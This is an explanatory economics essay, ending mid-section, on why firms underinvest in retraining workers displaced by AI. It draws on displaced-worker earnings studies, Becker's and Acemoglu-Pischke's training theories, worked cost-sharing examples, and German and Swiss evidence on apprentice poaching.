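# Why Firms Underinvest in Retraining Workers Displaced by AI, and What Corrects It

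## What does losing a job to AI cost a worker, and who could pay to retrain them?

Retraining teaches experienced workers new skills so that they can do a changed job or a different one. Employers, workers and governments all pay for some of it, and economists have long argued over whether they pay for enough. The question matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) can draft marketing copy, answer customers and write code. When AI takes over part of employees' work, their employer can train them for something else or lay them off. Training costs the firm money immediately, and the worker may take the new skills to a competitor. A layoff shifts much of the cost of adjusting onto the worker and some of it onto taxpayers.

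Governments have tried to shift that balance with payroll charges that fund training, personal training accounts, and help for people who have lost their jobs. The value of these measures depends partly on how much losing a job costs a worker.

### What a lost job costs

A displaced worker is someone who loses a steady job because the work has gone, not because of their own conduct. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. According to the bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 7.4 million Americans lost jobs this way from 2023 through 2025, and 3.3 million of them had been with their employer for at least three years. About two-thirds of that longer-serving group had work again by January 2026. Of those who had gone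 from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier.

Those pay figures probably flatter the picture, for a reason that came out of the classic study of the subject. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, found that long-serving workers who left distressed firms suffered long-term losses averaging 25 percent a year. The working paper of the same name, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), gives the method in full. They linked Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records for 1974 to 1986 to records of the employers, and followed workers who had stayed with one firm since at least 1974: 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986, and 14,028 who did not. Their model has roughly this form:

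earnings = the worker's own usual level + the general level that quarter + an effect of age and sex + the effect of having left *k* quarters ago + noise

The fourth term is the loss, the gap between what a worker earned and what they would have earned by keeping the job. The economists estimated it separately for each quarter from five years before the departure to more than six years after. To exclude people who had quit or done poor work, they looked separately at firms whose workforce had shrunk more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

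Six years after the layoff, workers from those firms still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, and the gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their earnings began to fall three years before the layoff, and in their last quarter on the job they already earned about $1,000 less than expected. Comparing new pay with pay just before the layoff therefore understates the loss. If the economists had used only one year of earlier earnings, their estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller.

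Workers lost pay even when they found similar new jobs. Manufacturing workers who left manufacturing lost 38 percent of their pay, and those who found work in the same industry still lost 20 percent. Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in those years, but the economists estimated that a job market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average loss by only 30 percent. Workers who left firms that had shrunk less did far better and recovered within three to five years.

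An average of this kind can mislead. *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) followed 15,500 people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. It compared each person with a synthetic twin, a weighted blend of workers of the same sex, education, industry and occupation whose employers stayed open and whose earnings had followed the same path. Over five years the displaced workers lost an average of 1.26 years' worth of their old earnings, but a minority with catastrophic losses pulled that average up. The most common loss was 0.28 years, or a little over three months' pay, and 3,631 people ended up ahead of their twins.

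Losses varied widely even among workers from the same firm. When a heating and air-conditioning company closed in 2000, 30 of its workers entered the study, 29 of whom had completed an apprenticeship. Roughly a third saw their earnings fall sharply at once, while many others kept pace with their twins. Across the whole sample, education, age, sex, occupation, place and the closing firm together explained 17 percent of the variation in losses, so an official could not have predicted with much confidence, at the time of closure, which workers would lose the most.

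The two studies treat workers with no recorded pay differently. Jacobson and colleagues included only workers with some wages in every calendar year, which leaves out the worst cases. Hanushek and colleagues counted workers without recorded pay as earning nothing, even if they had retired or gone into business for themselves, which can overstate losses. In a column for the policy site VoxEU, Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) put the persistent loss across the literature at 15 to 25 percent of earnings.

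*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an early comparison by Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the bank Goldman Sachs. Mei looked at people who had lost jobs with high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up a large share of the occupation's tasks. Since 2025, they have taken about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new job, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later. Mei found effects of about this size in earlier waves of technology too. The evidence is recent, and people in exposed jobs can lose them for reasons other than AI, such as when an advertising agency loses a client.

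### General and specific skills

A displaced worker's pay may stay low for years because some of her skills were useful only at her old firm. Economists call these specific skills, as distinct from general skills, which are worth as much to other employers as to the present one. A claims handler at an insurance company who learns SQL, the standard language for searching databases, could use it just as well at a bank or a hospital. But if she has memorized the company's private codes for thirty years of old policies, that knowledge is worth nothing once she leaves.

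*Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Woodbury, 2020) found that people who lost jobs in the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly wages dropped at once and recovered slowly, if at all. Leaving an employer that paid everyone well explained only 11 percent of the average loss. The main sources seemed to be the loss of specific skills or of an unusually good match between worker and employer. Jacobson and colleagues doubted the skills explanation because workers who had simply lost specific skills should have seen their pay grow faster than usual as they built up new ones, and it did not. The distinction matters because retraining can replace a skill but can do little about a lost match.

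Knowing how to assess an insurance claim is a general skill because it is useful at every insurer, so a claims handler laid off by one can use it at another. But if every insurer hands claims to AI software, the skill loses its value everywhere at once. Mei's work on four decades of technological job loss is consistent with this. Workers who had spent less time in the lost job did better afterwards, and Mei thought this was probably because their skills were less tied to one occupation.

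### When is too little training too little?

Underinvestment in training means not providing training whose total benefit exceeds its cost. That total includes benefits to the firm, the worker, other employers who may later hire the worker, and taxpayers.

Suppose a course for the claims handler costs $4,000, including the working hours she misses. Her firm would gain $1,500 from it before she moves on. She would gain $2,000 in take-home pay, her next employer $1,000 in output that it never paid for, and the treasury $500 in tax. The gains total $5,000, so the course is worth doing, but none of the four would gain enough to buy it alone. Why they don't split the bill is a separate question. There is underinvestment if nobody buys the course, but not if the handler buys it herself, even though her firm would then have spent nothing.

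A low training budget is therefore weak evidence of underinvestment by itself. The firm may hire people who already have the skills, or the available courses may be too poor to be worth taking. A good deal of training also never passes through a budget. In *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, businesses around New York described informal show-and-tell sessions and colleagues teaching one another, alongside workshops and outside consultants. To establish underinvestment, researchers must find training that nobody did and estimate its value to everyone it would have affected, which is much harder than reading company accounts.

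### The worker who stays and the worker who goes

In public debate, "retraining" can mean either that a firm changes a job and trains the worker who will keep doing it, or that a worker the firm has let go learns to do a job elsewhere. The same parties could pay in both cases, but for different reasons.

| Who could pay | Worker the firm keeps | Worker the firm lets go |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Gains extra output for as long as the worker stays | Gains almost nothing from the skill; pays out of goodwill, for its reputation, or because a contract or law requires it |
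| The worker | Can accept lower pay during training, or study in free time, in the hope of a raise | Gains whatever the skill adds to pay, but has to find the money just as the wages stop |
| The state | May end up paying for training that the firm would have done anyway (deadweight) | Recovers part of the cost through lower benefits and higher tax |

A firm has some self-interest in retraining workers it keeps, but almost none in retraining those who have left. That leaves only the worker, who has no wage, and the government to pay. Claims that firms are "retraining rather than replacing" their people can be accurate and still leave out the workers who were replaced. The New York businesses mostly taught staff to do their current jobs better with AI, for example by showing them how to write good instructions for a chatbot or check its answers. Few were preparing anyone for an entirely new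 role.

### How far had AI displacement gone by late 2026?

AI has displaced few workers so far if judged by layoffs, though the measures are crude. In August 2026 the New York Fed's economists asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey what they had done about their workforces because of AI in the previous six months. Among service firms that use AI, 4 percent had laid people off, up from 1 percent a year earlier. Just over a third had retrained staff, the most common response. About 15 percent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13 percent had hired more. No manufacturer reported a layoff.

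*Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) reported that 10 percent of AI-using service firms laid people off because of AI in 2024. That share fell to 1 percent in 2025 and rose to 4 percent in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of service firms using AI grew from 25 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026. As a share of all service firms, those that made such layoffs therefore went from about 2.5 percent to 0.4 percent and back to 2.4 percent. These figures come from a survey of one region that counts firms, not the people they dismissed. Managers' forecasts have been a poor guide to layoffs. In 2024 about 13 percent expected to make layoffs because of AI within six months, but a year later 1 percent reported any.

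Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put the number of corporate layoffs attributed to AI at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By comparison, some 7.4 million people nationwide lost jobs to closures, a lack of work and abolished positions over three years. The monthly number has not climbed steadily. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own tally, recorded 38,579 announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

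Dong and Briggs counted a layoff only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. Some companies may name AI when the real cause is a weak market or a need to pay for data centres, which would make the count too high. The count also leaves out jobs that companies cut by freezing hiring or not replacing people who leave. Goldman's separate modelling suggests that these omissions are large: as of June, it estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month, more than twice the average rate of announced layoffs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the bank's researchers in August still describing the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, a Goldman memo described the effects as spreading from technology into finance, telecoms and administrative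 services.

The largest number is an estimate of jobs that were never created. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–2019 trend (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

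The 1.5 million figure is the gap between the actual number and an extended trend line. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, so the figure should not be read as the toll of AI. Comparing occupations gives better evidence that AI plays some part. In a payroll study that Lichtenberg also described, economists at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

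A graduate who would have got a junior post in 2019 but does not get one in 2026 has not lost a job, so she does not appear in layoff counts or meet the official definition of a displaced worker. A programme that uses that definition would turn her away, and she has no former employer to pay for her training.

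## Why would a firm refuse to pay for training that is worth its cost?

Four parties stood to gain from the claims handler's course, but none would have gained enough to justify paying for it alone, and part of the benefit would have gone to people who paid nothing. Economists have disagreed for more than a century about how large that part is, who receives it, and whether it leads to too little training.

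### Pigou's worry and Becker's answer

*Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), a survey of training theories, traces this worry to the British economist Arthur Pigou. He argued in 1912 that firms would spend too little on their workers' skills because a trained worker can quit and use those skills for another employer.

In his MIT course notes, *Labor Economics, 14.661. Lectures 7-9*, Acemoglu (2024) explains that a firm can recover the cost of training a worker only by paying her less than she then produces. But other firms can use the same skill, so they can profit by offering her slightly more than her current wage, and they will outbid each other until her pay equals her output. That leaves nothing to cover the cost of her training, so a firm that expects this won't train its workers.

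Gary Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, looked at the same bidding from the worker's side. If rival firms push her pay up to her full output, she collects the whole return on her training, so she has every reason to pay for it. She can do that without writing a cheque, by accepting a lower wage while she learns. Becker's rule for a trainee's pay is:

pay during training = what she could have produced by working the whole time − the full cost of the training

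Firms in this account provide general training only because they bear none of its cost, which includes teachers, materials and the output lost while the worker is learning. Workers get all the training that is worth its cost, because the person who gains from it also decides how much to buy. The poaching externality (the gain another employer gets, without paying for the training, when it hires a worker someone else trained) is zero, because the new employer pays her the full value of her work.

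Some careers do work like this. American military pilots fly for modest pay and then move to the airlines for much more. Securities brokers, many of them with business degrees, work for close to the minimum wage until they get their professional certificate.

In this theory, people train too little only when they cannot raise the money, so governments should improve the market for loans. A general subsidy would do harm because people who could already afford the right amount of training would buy too much.

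### Firms that pay anyway

Some firms do pay for general skills, so Becker's account can't be right about every labour market. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an exam set by outsiders, so most of what they learn is useful across their trade. A 1991 survey by Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training put the cost of an apprentice at just under DM 30,000 a year and the value of the apprentice's work at about DM 12,000, leaving the average firm with a net cost of about DM 18,000.

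The net cost depends heavily on the accounting. Many trainers also do ordinary work and would be employed anyway, and leaving out their pay cuts the net cost to about DM 6,000. If apprentices' work is also worth twice the estimate, the average firm makes a net gain. Even then, firms with more than 500 employees lose around DM 7,500 a year on each apprentice. American temporary-work agencies are a clearer example. Most large ones pay for typing and computer courses for any worker who wants to learn, and they cannot require anyone to stay afterwards.

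Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, explain a firm's willingness to pay for general training by wage compression, which means that pay rises by less than output as skills rise. Suppose a worker produces $60,000 a year and earns $52,000, so the firm keeps $8,000. Training raises her output to $65,000. If her pay rises to $57,000, the firm still keeps $8,000 and gains nothing from the training. If her pay rises only to $55,000, the firm keeps $10,000, $2,000 a year more than before. A firm therefore has a reason to pay for training only if the gap between what workers produce and what they earn widens as they become more skilled.

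Training can widen the gap between what a worker produces and what she is paid, for several reasons. Changing jobs takes time and effort, and so does replacing someone who leaves, so worker and firm both lose something if they part. They therefore bargain over what she produces, and the firm gets a share of any increase. General skills may also be worth more when combined with skills specific to the firm. A claims handler who knows her company's codes for old policies can do more with SQL there than a newcomer could.

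Other employers may also be unable to tell how good a worker is. Firms tend to keep their best people and let weaker ones go, so outside employers offer job-seekers cautious wages. A worker's present employer can then keep her for less than she is worth. Acemoglu cites evidence from Germany, where apprentices who leave their firm for military service go on to earn more than those who stay, even though they are on average less able. Other employers can see that these apprentices left to serve, and not because the firm thought they were weak.

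Pay floors can have a similar effect. When training raises a worker's output up to the level of the minimum wage, the firm keeps the full gain because it does not have to raise her pay.

Training seems to raise workers' output more than their pay. Acemoglu and Pischke report American surveys in which output rose about ten times as much as pay, although employers estimated the output themselves and could have exaggerated it. International comparisons give weaker support. In the mid-1980s, a worker at the 90th percentile of pay earned about 5.6 times as much as one at the 10th in the United States, and about 2.3 times as much in Germany. About 72 percent of young German workers received formal training from a company, against 10 percent of Americans in their first seven years of work. The two training figures were collected by different methods, and another American survey gives 17 percent,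 but method alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

Other economists think firms may pay for general training even where the outside market pays for skill in full. Booth and Zoega, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm Financed General Training?*, conclude that wage compression makes firms more willing to pay but is not strictly necessary. Kessler and Lülfesmann (2002), in *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited*, show how a firm could gain even if every rival paid the full value of general skills. Suppose a worker produces $100,000, of which $40,000 comes from skills she could use anywhere. She bargains for half of the total and earns $50,000, more than the $40,000 a rival would pay. General training that adds $1,000 to her output then raises her pay by $500, and the firm keeps the other $500. This works only if she already has a good deal of skill specific to the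 firm, which is more likely for a long-serving employee than a new one.

### Where the firm stops training

The theory can be summarized in two conditions. Let *t* be the amount of training, *f(t)* what the worker produces, *w(t)* what she earns, *c(t)* what the training costs and *q* the chance that she stays at the firm. A prime marks the change from a little more training, so *f′(t)* is the extra output from one more hour of training.

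Society should stop where: f′(t) = c′(t)

The firm, if it decides alone, stops where: q[f′(t) − w′(t)] = c′(t)

Each further hour of training usually adds less output and costs more. Society should keep training workers until the last hour's benefit just covers its cost. The firm faces the same cost but gains less, because it has to give the worker a raise and she may leave, so it stops sooner. In Becker's market the raise equals the extra output, so the firm gains nothing and pays for no training, however long its workers stay.

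If the firm and the worker could decide together and share the bill, they would go further. Assuming that her next employer would give her the same raise, the pair would stop where:

q f′(t) + (1 − q) w′(t) = c′(t)

The firm and the worker count all of the extra output if she stays, but only her raise if she leaves. They leave out (1 − q)[f′(t) − w′(t)], the next employer's profit on a skill it did not pay for. This poaching externality is large only when workers are likely to move and their new employers pay them less than the skill is worth.

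Stevens (1994), in *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, found that underinvestment in training is worst at intermediate levels of competition for workers. A worker with no other possible employer cannot be poached, and a worker with dozens gets the full value of her skill in pay. With, say, four or five, she can leave, but too few firms are bidding to raise her pay to that full value.

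A worker's chance of staying also depends on what other firms do. When many able people change jobs, employers think better of job-changers and pay them more, so more people move and firms have less reason to train. Firms have more reason to train their own staff when few people move, because employers are suspicious of those who do and pay them less. Acemoglu uses the two patterns as a rough sketch of the United States and Germany. He and Pischke cite figures showing that the median American man holds six jobs in his first ten years of work, and the median German man one or two. A single American firm cannot switch to the German pattern by itself, and it is not obvious that it should want to, since people often move to jobs that suit them better. In Stevens's model in *Human Capital and Competition*, the pattern with more turnover leaves people better off when both are possible.

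### A $10,000 course, divided up

Suppose training costs $10,000 and adds $5,000 a year to a worker's output for four years, after which the skill is out of date. The worker receives $3,000 of that each year in higher pay, whoever employs her. At the end of each year, 15 percent of workers leave for other jobs that use the skill. This example leaves out discounting and taxes.

| Year | Chance she is still at the firm | Gain to the worker | Expected gain to the firm | Expected gain to later employers |
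|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $3,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 2 | 85% | $3,000 | $1,700 | $300 |
| 3 | 72% | $3,000 | $1,445 | $555 |
| 4 | 61% | $3,000 | $1,228 | $772 |
| Total | | $12,000 | about $6,370 | about $1,630 |

The training costs $10,000 and raises the worker's output by $20,000 over four years, but the firm refuses to pay for it because it expects to get back only $6,370. The firm keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of output while she works there, and the chance that she is still there averages about 80 percent over the four years, so it expects to receive about 32 cents of each dollar.

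Poaching accounts for the smallest share of the gain. If nobody ever left, the firm's gain would rise to $8,000, and it would still refuse to pay $10,000 for the course. The firm also ignores a larger sum, the $12,000 that goes to the worker. She and the firm together gain $18,370, so they would both be better off splitting the cost. If the firm paid $6,000 and she paid $4,000, the firm would come out $370 ahead and she would come out $8,000 ahead. She would profit even if she paid the whole $10,000 herself. Poaching alone would prevent the training only if the course cost between $18,370 and $20,000.

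The ranking would change if 40 percent of workers left each year and pay rose by only $1,500. Later employers would then get about $6,380, the firm $7,620 and the worker $6,000. Poaching matters most in trades where people change employers often and skills earn little extra pay. Finding out how many trades are like that requires data.

### Why the worker doesn't make up the difference

A bank will charge a worker a high rate for a $4,000 training loan or turn her down, even if she stands to gain $12,000 from the training. It will lend her that much to buy a car because it can repossess the car if she defaults, but it cannot take back her knowledge of databases. It also knows less than she does about how hard she will study and whether she is likely to use the skill.

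Becker's alternative was for workers to take a pay cut during training, which suits some better than others. His examples were apprentices and hospital interns, who are young and expect their pay to climb. For a 45-year-old with a mortgage who earns $52,000, a $10,000 cut is almost a fifth of a year's pay. Acemoglu also points out that when training costs more than the worker produces while learning, even working for nothing would not cover the cost.

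Sometimes the law or a union agreement forbids the pay cut that would finance a worker's training. A minimum wage limits how far a low-paid worker can lower her pay, so Becker's theory predicts that a higher minimum means less training. *Minimum Wages and On-the-Job Training*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, argues that a higher minimum can also push firms to train the workers they now have to pay more. This incentive applies only to workers the firm wants to keep. Acemoglu and Pischke found no evidence that training fell after the state and federal increases in the United States between 1987 and 1992.

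She may also doubt that the skill will last. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to stay useful for two years or four. Her expected gain drops to $9,000, so she would lose money on average by paying the $10,000 herself. The expected gain to everyone is still $15,000, so the course remains worth doing. She also cannot spread the risk, because she has only one career, whereas a large firm that trains hundreds of people in different skills can offset the failures with the successes. Stevens (1999), in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?*, treats this inability to insure future earnings as a cause of too little training, alongside the difficulty of borrowing. A student loan on generous terms would solve the borrowing problem but leave her in debt if the skill went out of date.

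A worker who accepts lower pay in return for training also has to trust the firm, which might put her to ordinary work and keep the savings. A court would have trouble ruling on such a dispute, because much of the training consists of advice and practice that nobody writes down. A worker who expects to be cheated will not take the pay cut, and Acemoglu shows that training then falls to zero, as Pigou feared. Germany addresses this partly through works councils, which represent employees inside the firm and check on apprentices' training, and through chambers of industry and crafts, which certify that the firm is fit to provide it.

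The firm could get around most of these obstacles by paying the full $10,000 now and giving her a raise of $2,400 a year instead of $3,000. After four years the firm would have taken in $10,400, and she would have gained $9,600 without putting up any money. But the firm takes in that much only if she stays all four years. If 15 percent of workers leave each year, it can expect only about $8,290, and its smaller raises make it easier for rivals to hire them away.

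She can promise to stay, but courts do not force people to keep working for an employer. *Does Poaching Distort Training?* (Moen and Rosén, 2002) describes one way to enforce the promise, which is to charge a worker who quits a fee equal to the profit the firm loses. If she left after one year, she would owe three years of profit at $2,600 a year, or $7,800. Few workers could pay that out of savings, and a worker who could not would have to stay until the four years were up, even with a bad manager or in a job that did not suit her.

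A course that would benefit both the firm and the worker may not happen. The firm will not pay her share of the cost because she can take the skills to another employer, and she often cannot pay it herself.

### When the firm is letting her go

In Pigou's account the worker chooses to leave, but in a layoff the firm decides, and it knows roughly when she will go. The chance that she stays, *q*, is then zero, so the firm's side of the condition is also zero, however compressed her wages are and however valuable the training. Acemoglu and Pischke state that their result, in which firms pay for general skills, requires some chance that the worker will still be there to use them.

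If a worker who was about to lose her job took the same $10,000 course and found a new job that used the skill straight away, she would still gain $12,000, but the remaining $8,000 would all go to her new employers. The share going to other employers, which is the concern of poaching theory, is therefore 40 percent for dismissed workers, compared with 8 percent for those who stay. If it took her a year to find that job, she would gain $9,000 and her new employers $6,000. Society would still be $5,000 ahead after the cost of the course, but she would lose $1,000 if she paid for it herself.

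She can no longer pay for training by accepting a lower wage, because she has no wage to reduce. Lenders are also likely to be warier of her. The training may cost less, though, because part of the $10,000 was the output that a firm lost while she was in class. Without a job, she loses only the time she could have spent looking for one.

A subsidy that gets a firm to train workers it means to keep can fail completely for workers it has decided to dismiss. If the firm means to keep the worker, a grant of $3,700 towards a $10,000 course would cut its cost to $6,300, just below its expected gain, and it would provide the training. If the course cost $7,000, a grant of $700 would be enough. If the firm has decided to dismiss the worker, a grant of $9,000 towards the $10,000 course would still leave it with a $1,000 loss, and a grant of the full $10,000 would only make it indifferent. Wider costs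 of a layoff, such as unemployment benefits, give the firm no extra reason to train unless it has to pay them.

This is why a government that wants to help both groups will probably need two policies. An employer grant can persuade a firm to train workers who are staying. For workers who are leaving, the money has to go to them or to a training provider. But Acemoglu and Pischke note that public courses separate learning from real production, where much of it happens, and that their content may lag behind what businesses want. Employer grants can also fail, because a firm can take the money without changing its training if officials cannot check the quality.

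### Could the market already be getting it right?

Moen and Rosén challenge the case for subsidies with a model in which some firms are good at training workers and others are good at using workers who already have skills. Workers in the model should therefore change jobs once they are trained. But hiring costs money, and firms keep entering the market to hire trained workers until the profit on each hire just covers the cost of finding one.

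Their main result is that if a firm and its worker maximize their joint income, the market provides the right amount of training given the difficulty of matching people to jobs. In the $10,000 example, the $1,630 that goes to later employers is no longer a net gain to them, because they have spent that much on recruiting. The true gain to society is then $18,370, the same amount the worker and the firm together take into account.

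They also look at firms that cannot commit in advance to what they will pay a trained worker. Such a firm pays her less than she produces, so she spends too much effort looking for another job, and too many firms spend money trying to hire her. Training then tends to be lower than it would be in an ideal world, but subsidizing it makes things worse. The waste from excessive job-changing lowers society's return on training by as much as it lowers the return to the firm and the worker, and a subsidy would pay for more training without reducing that waste.

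In their model, a subsidy can help if it is paired with a measure that slows job-changing. They suggest taxing firms that poach trained workers. Because officials may struggle to tell those firms from the ones that do the training, the model also considers taxing both. A tax on all firms' profits would slow job-changing as much as a tax on only the poaching firms' profits, but a payroll tax on all firms would slow it far less.

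The result is a useful warning against the common inference that the state should pay for training because workers can leave. But it rests on assumptions that matter a great deal for these workers. The most important is that the firm and the worker choose the amount of training together, for their joint benefit. Moen and Rosén assume this even in the version of their model where the firm later underpays the worker. They also assume that she can take a very low wage while she learns, or buy her way into the job, and that nobody has trouble borrowing. This assumes away the largest obstacle in the $10,000 example. If the firm decides alone, it will pay no more than $6,370 for a course that is worth $18,370 to the pair, and the proof that subsidies do harm no longer applies.

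Moen and Rosén also assume that workers with different skills look for jobs in separate markets. If trained and untrained people instead apply for the same vacancies, each newly trained person makes it more worthwhile for firms to advertise jobs. This also helps the other applicants, but the trained person gets no reward for it, so too little training is the likely result, as Moen and Rosén acknowledge. They reply that employers list the skills they require, so the markets are at least partly separate. This is convincing for nurses and electricians, who have licences, but less so for skills people pick up from colleagues, as in the show-and-tell sessions that the New York businesses described, because no certificate records them.

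The assumption that new firms can freely enter the market to hire workers is a smaller worry. If the number of hiring firms is fixed, their main result still holds as long as the worker and firm fully cooperate, but it may not hold if the firm alone sets the worker's later pay. In *Should Firms Be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?* (2001), the published version of her earlier paper, Stevens models a market that new firms cannot freely enter to hire trained workers, and finds that a government can improve outcomes by requiring firms to train more people. A town with three insurance companies is closer to Stevens's model than to theirs.

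Subsidies also do better in a model closely related to theirs. *Productivity Spillovers through Labor Mobility in Search* studies firms that innovate and others that copy them by hiring their workers. When the innovators cannot commit to long-term wages, subsidizing innovation and taxing imitation makes people better off, and so does letting firms charge a fee for quitting. Restricting workers' freedom to move always makes them worse off. The result is about innovation and does not apply directly to training, but it shows how much the case for subsidies depends on the details of the model.

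Finally, Moen and Rosén's model has no layoffs. Workers leave the firm that trained them only for a better job or retirement. The firm therefore always has some prospect of profiting from the workers it trains, and workers always have a wage from which to pay their share. Neither is true of a claims handler whose department is closing, so the finding is not a reason to deny her help with retraining.

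## Do firms in fact train too little?

Economic theory can support almost any answer to this question. In practice, the answer depends on how often firms lose the people they train and whether they train more when they expect workers to stay. Researchers have studied both, but almost entirely among employed people.

### How often do poachers take newly trained workers?

Poaching is hard to measure because employment records show that a worker moved, but not whether the old employer wanted to keep her. Mohrenweiser, Backes-Gellner and Zwick (2011), in *Poaching and Firm Sponsored Training*, addressed this by studying German apprentices, whose contracts end the day after their final exam. They looked at graduates who changed employer within ten days and kept the same occupation. They counted a graduate as poached if she earned more at the end of her training than any apprentice in the same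 occupation who stayed at the firm, and also started her next job on higher pay than any of those who stayed. They took the first condition as a sign that the firm valued her most.

Suppose a firm trains three electricians and pays them €30, €29 and €28 a day in their last months of training. If the best-paid one leaves for a job at €95 a day and the firm keeps the other two on at €90, she counts as poached. If she leaves for a job at €85 to live nearer her family, she does not. If she stays and the colleague on €29 leaves for a job at €95, he does not count as poached either, because the firm may have had only one vacancy and wanted her for it.

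By this definition, poaching is rare. About 10 percent of graduates changed employer immediately, and 9.6 percent of those passed both tests, so poachers took roughly one graduate in a hundred. Only 2.9 percent of training firms lost anyone this way, or 4.1 percent under a looser version of the first test. Stockinger and Zwick (2017), in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets*, applied the same method to a larger dataset and found 855 poached graduates out of 134,602.

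Four out of five firms that lost an apprentice to poaching by another firm did so only once in five years. Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner (2019), the published version of the first study, reports that these firms were more likely to be in a temporary downturn, which makes it harder to match a rival's offer, and that they hardly changed their training afterwards.

However, the method leaves out firms that train one apprentice per occupation and firms that keep none of their graduates, both of which may be easier to poach from. It also leaves out anyone who moves six months later, before the firm has recovered much of its training cost. And it doesn't count firms that avoid poaching by paying more, though they earn less from training as a result. Stockinger and Zwick found that where more employers compete for an occupation, firms pay their apprentices more and widen the pay gaps between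 them, probably to keep the best.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns firms that never train. Stockinger and Zwick describe a Swiss study by Mühlemann and Wolter, in which firms with more competitors nearby trained fewer apprentices, mainly because some of them took on none. This was true only of firms that would have lost money on apprentices during the training. The German samples can't be used to test whether this happens in Germany too, because they include only firms that train, whereas 70 percent of the Swiss firms had no apprentices. In areas with 10 percent more competing employers, the German firms had 0.2 to 0.5 percent fewer apprentices, compared with about 2 percent fewer in Switzerland.

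Fear of poaching would explain the Swiss pattern, but so would some firms finding it cheaper to hire trained workers than to train their own. Stockinger and Zwick found that in crowded German labour markets, firms can hire from a larger and better pool of workers who completed apprenticeships elsewhere, and training their own apprentices costs more. Firms that make money on their apprentices would keep training them in either case, so the Swiss result is consistent with both explanations.

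### Why small firms train less

The firm in the $10,000 example also held back mainly because of the raise it would have to give, not because of poachers. In *Who Pays for Training?*, Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025) looked at which firms train to find out whether firms decide how much training workers get. In surveys covering more than 100 countries, larger firms were consistently more likely to offer training.

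Records from China and Mexico suggest part of the reason small firms train less. Firms that paid out a larger share of their sales in wages were less likely to train, and more productive firms were more likely to. Small firms tend to be less productive and to pay out more of their sales in wages, so they gain less from each new skill, and their workers are more likely to leave for a better-paying employer. The differences were a few percentage points at most, and firm size still mattered after accounting for wage share and productivity.

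The wage result suggests that firms, rather than workers, decide how much to train. If workers decided, firms that pay out more in wages should train more, because workers there would gain more from each skill. The economists found that these firms train less. They also found that European countries with more job turnover trained a smaller share of workers, and that a sizeable share of European workers had received training they did not want.

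They then built a model of the American economy and tried four ways of dividing the cost of training: the firm pays everything, the worker pays everything, the two choose the amount of training together for their joint benefit, or each pays a fixed share and whoever wants less training decides the amount. The last fitted best, with firms paying 30 percent. That share is inferred from the model, since nobody observed the actual bills. In this version firms decide how much training happens, because they want less of it than their workers do.

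In that model, firms provide only 21 percent of the training that would be best for everyone, and small firms fall furthest short. Subsidizing 69 percent of every firm's training costs would raise the country's output by 7 percent, after deducting training and recruitment costs.

The 21 percent figure may be too high, because the model assumes that workers gain skill only through training, not by doing the job. American workers' pay rises by about 89 percent over 40 years, and the economists chose the cost shares partly to reproduce that rise. If much of that rise comes from practice, the model overstates both the effect of training and the size of the shortage.

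This also affects the choice between the four arrangements. In the version of Ma and colleagues' model where firm and worker choose training together, as they do in Moen and Rosén's model, pay rises by only 24 percent over a career. That counts against joint choice only if training is supposed to explain most of the observed rise. A better reason to doubt joint choice is that it doesn't reproduce the pattern of larger firms training more.

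### What a high return does and doesn't prove

Almeida and Carneiro estimated that formal training earned large firms a return of 8.6 percent, according to *Product Market Competition, Labor Mobility, and Firm-Sponsored Training* (Ghosh, Morita and Sato, 2026). That return alone doesn't show that firms should train more.

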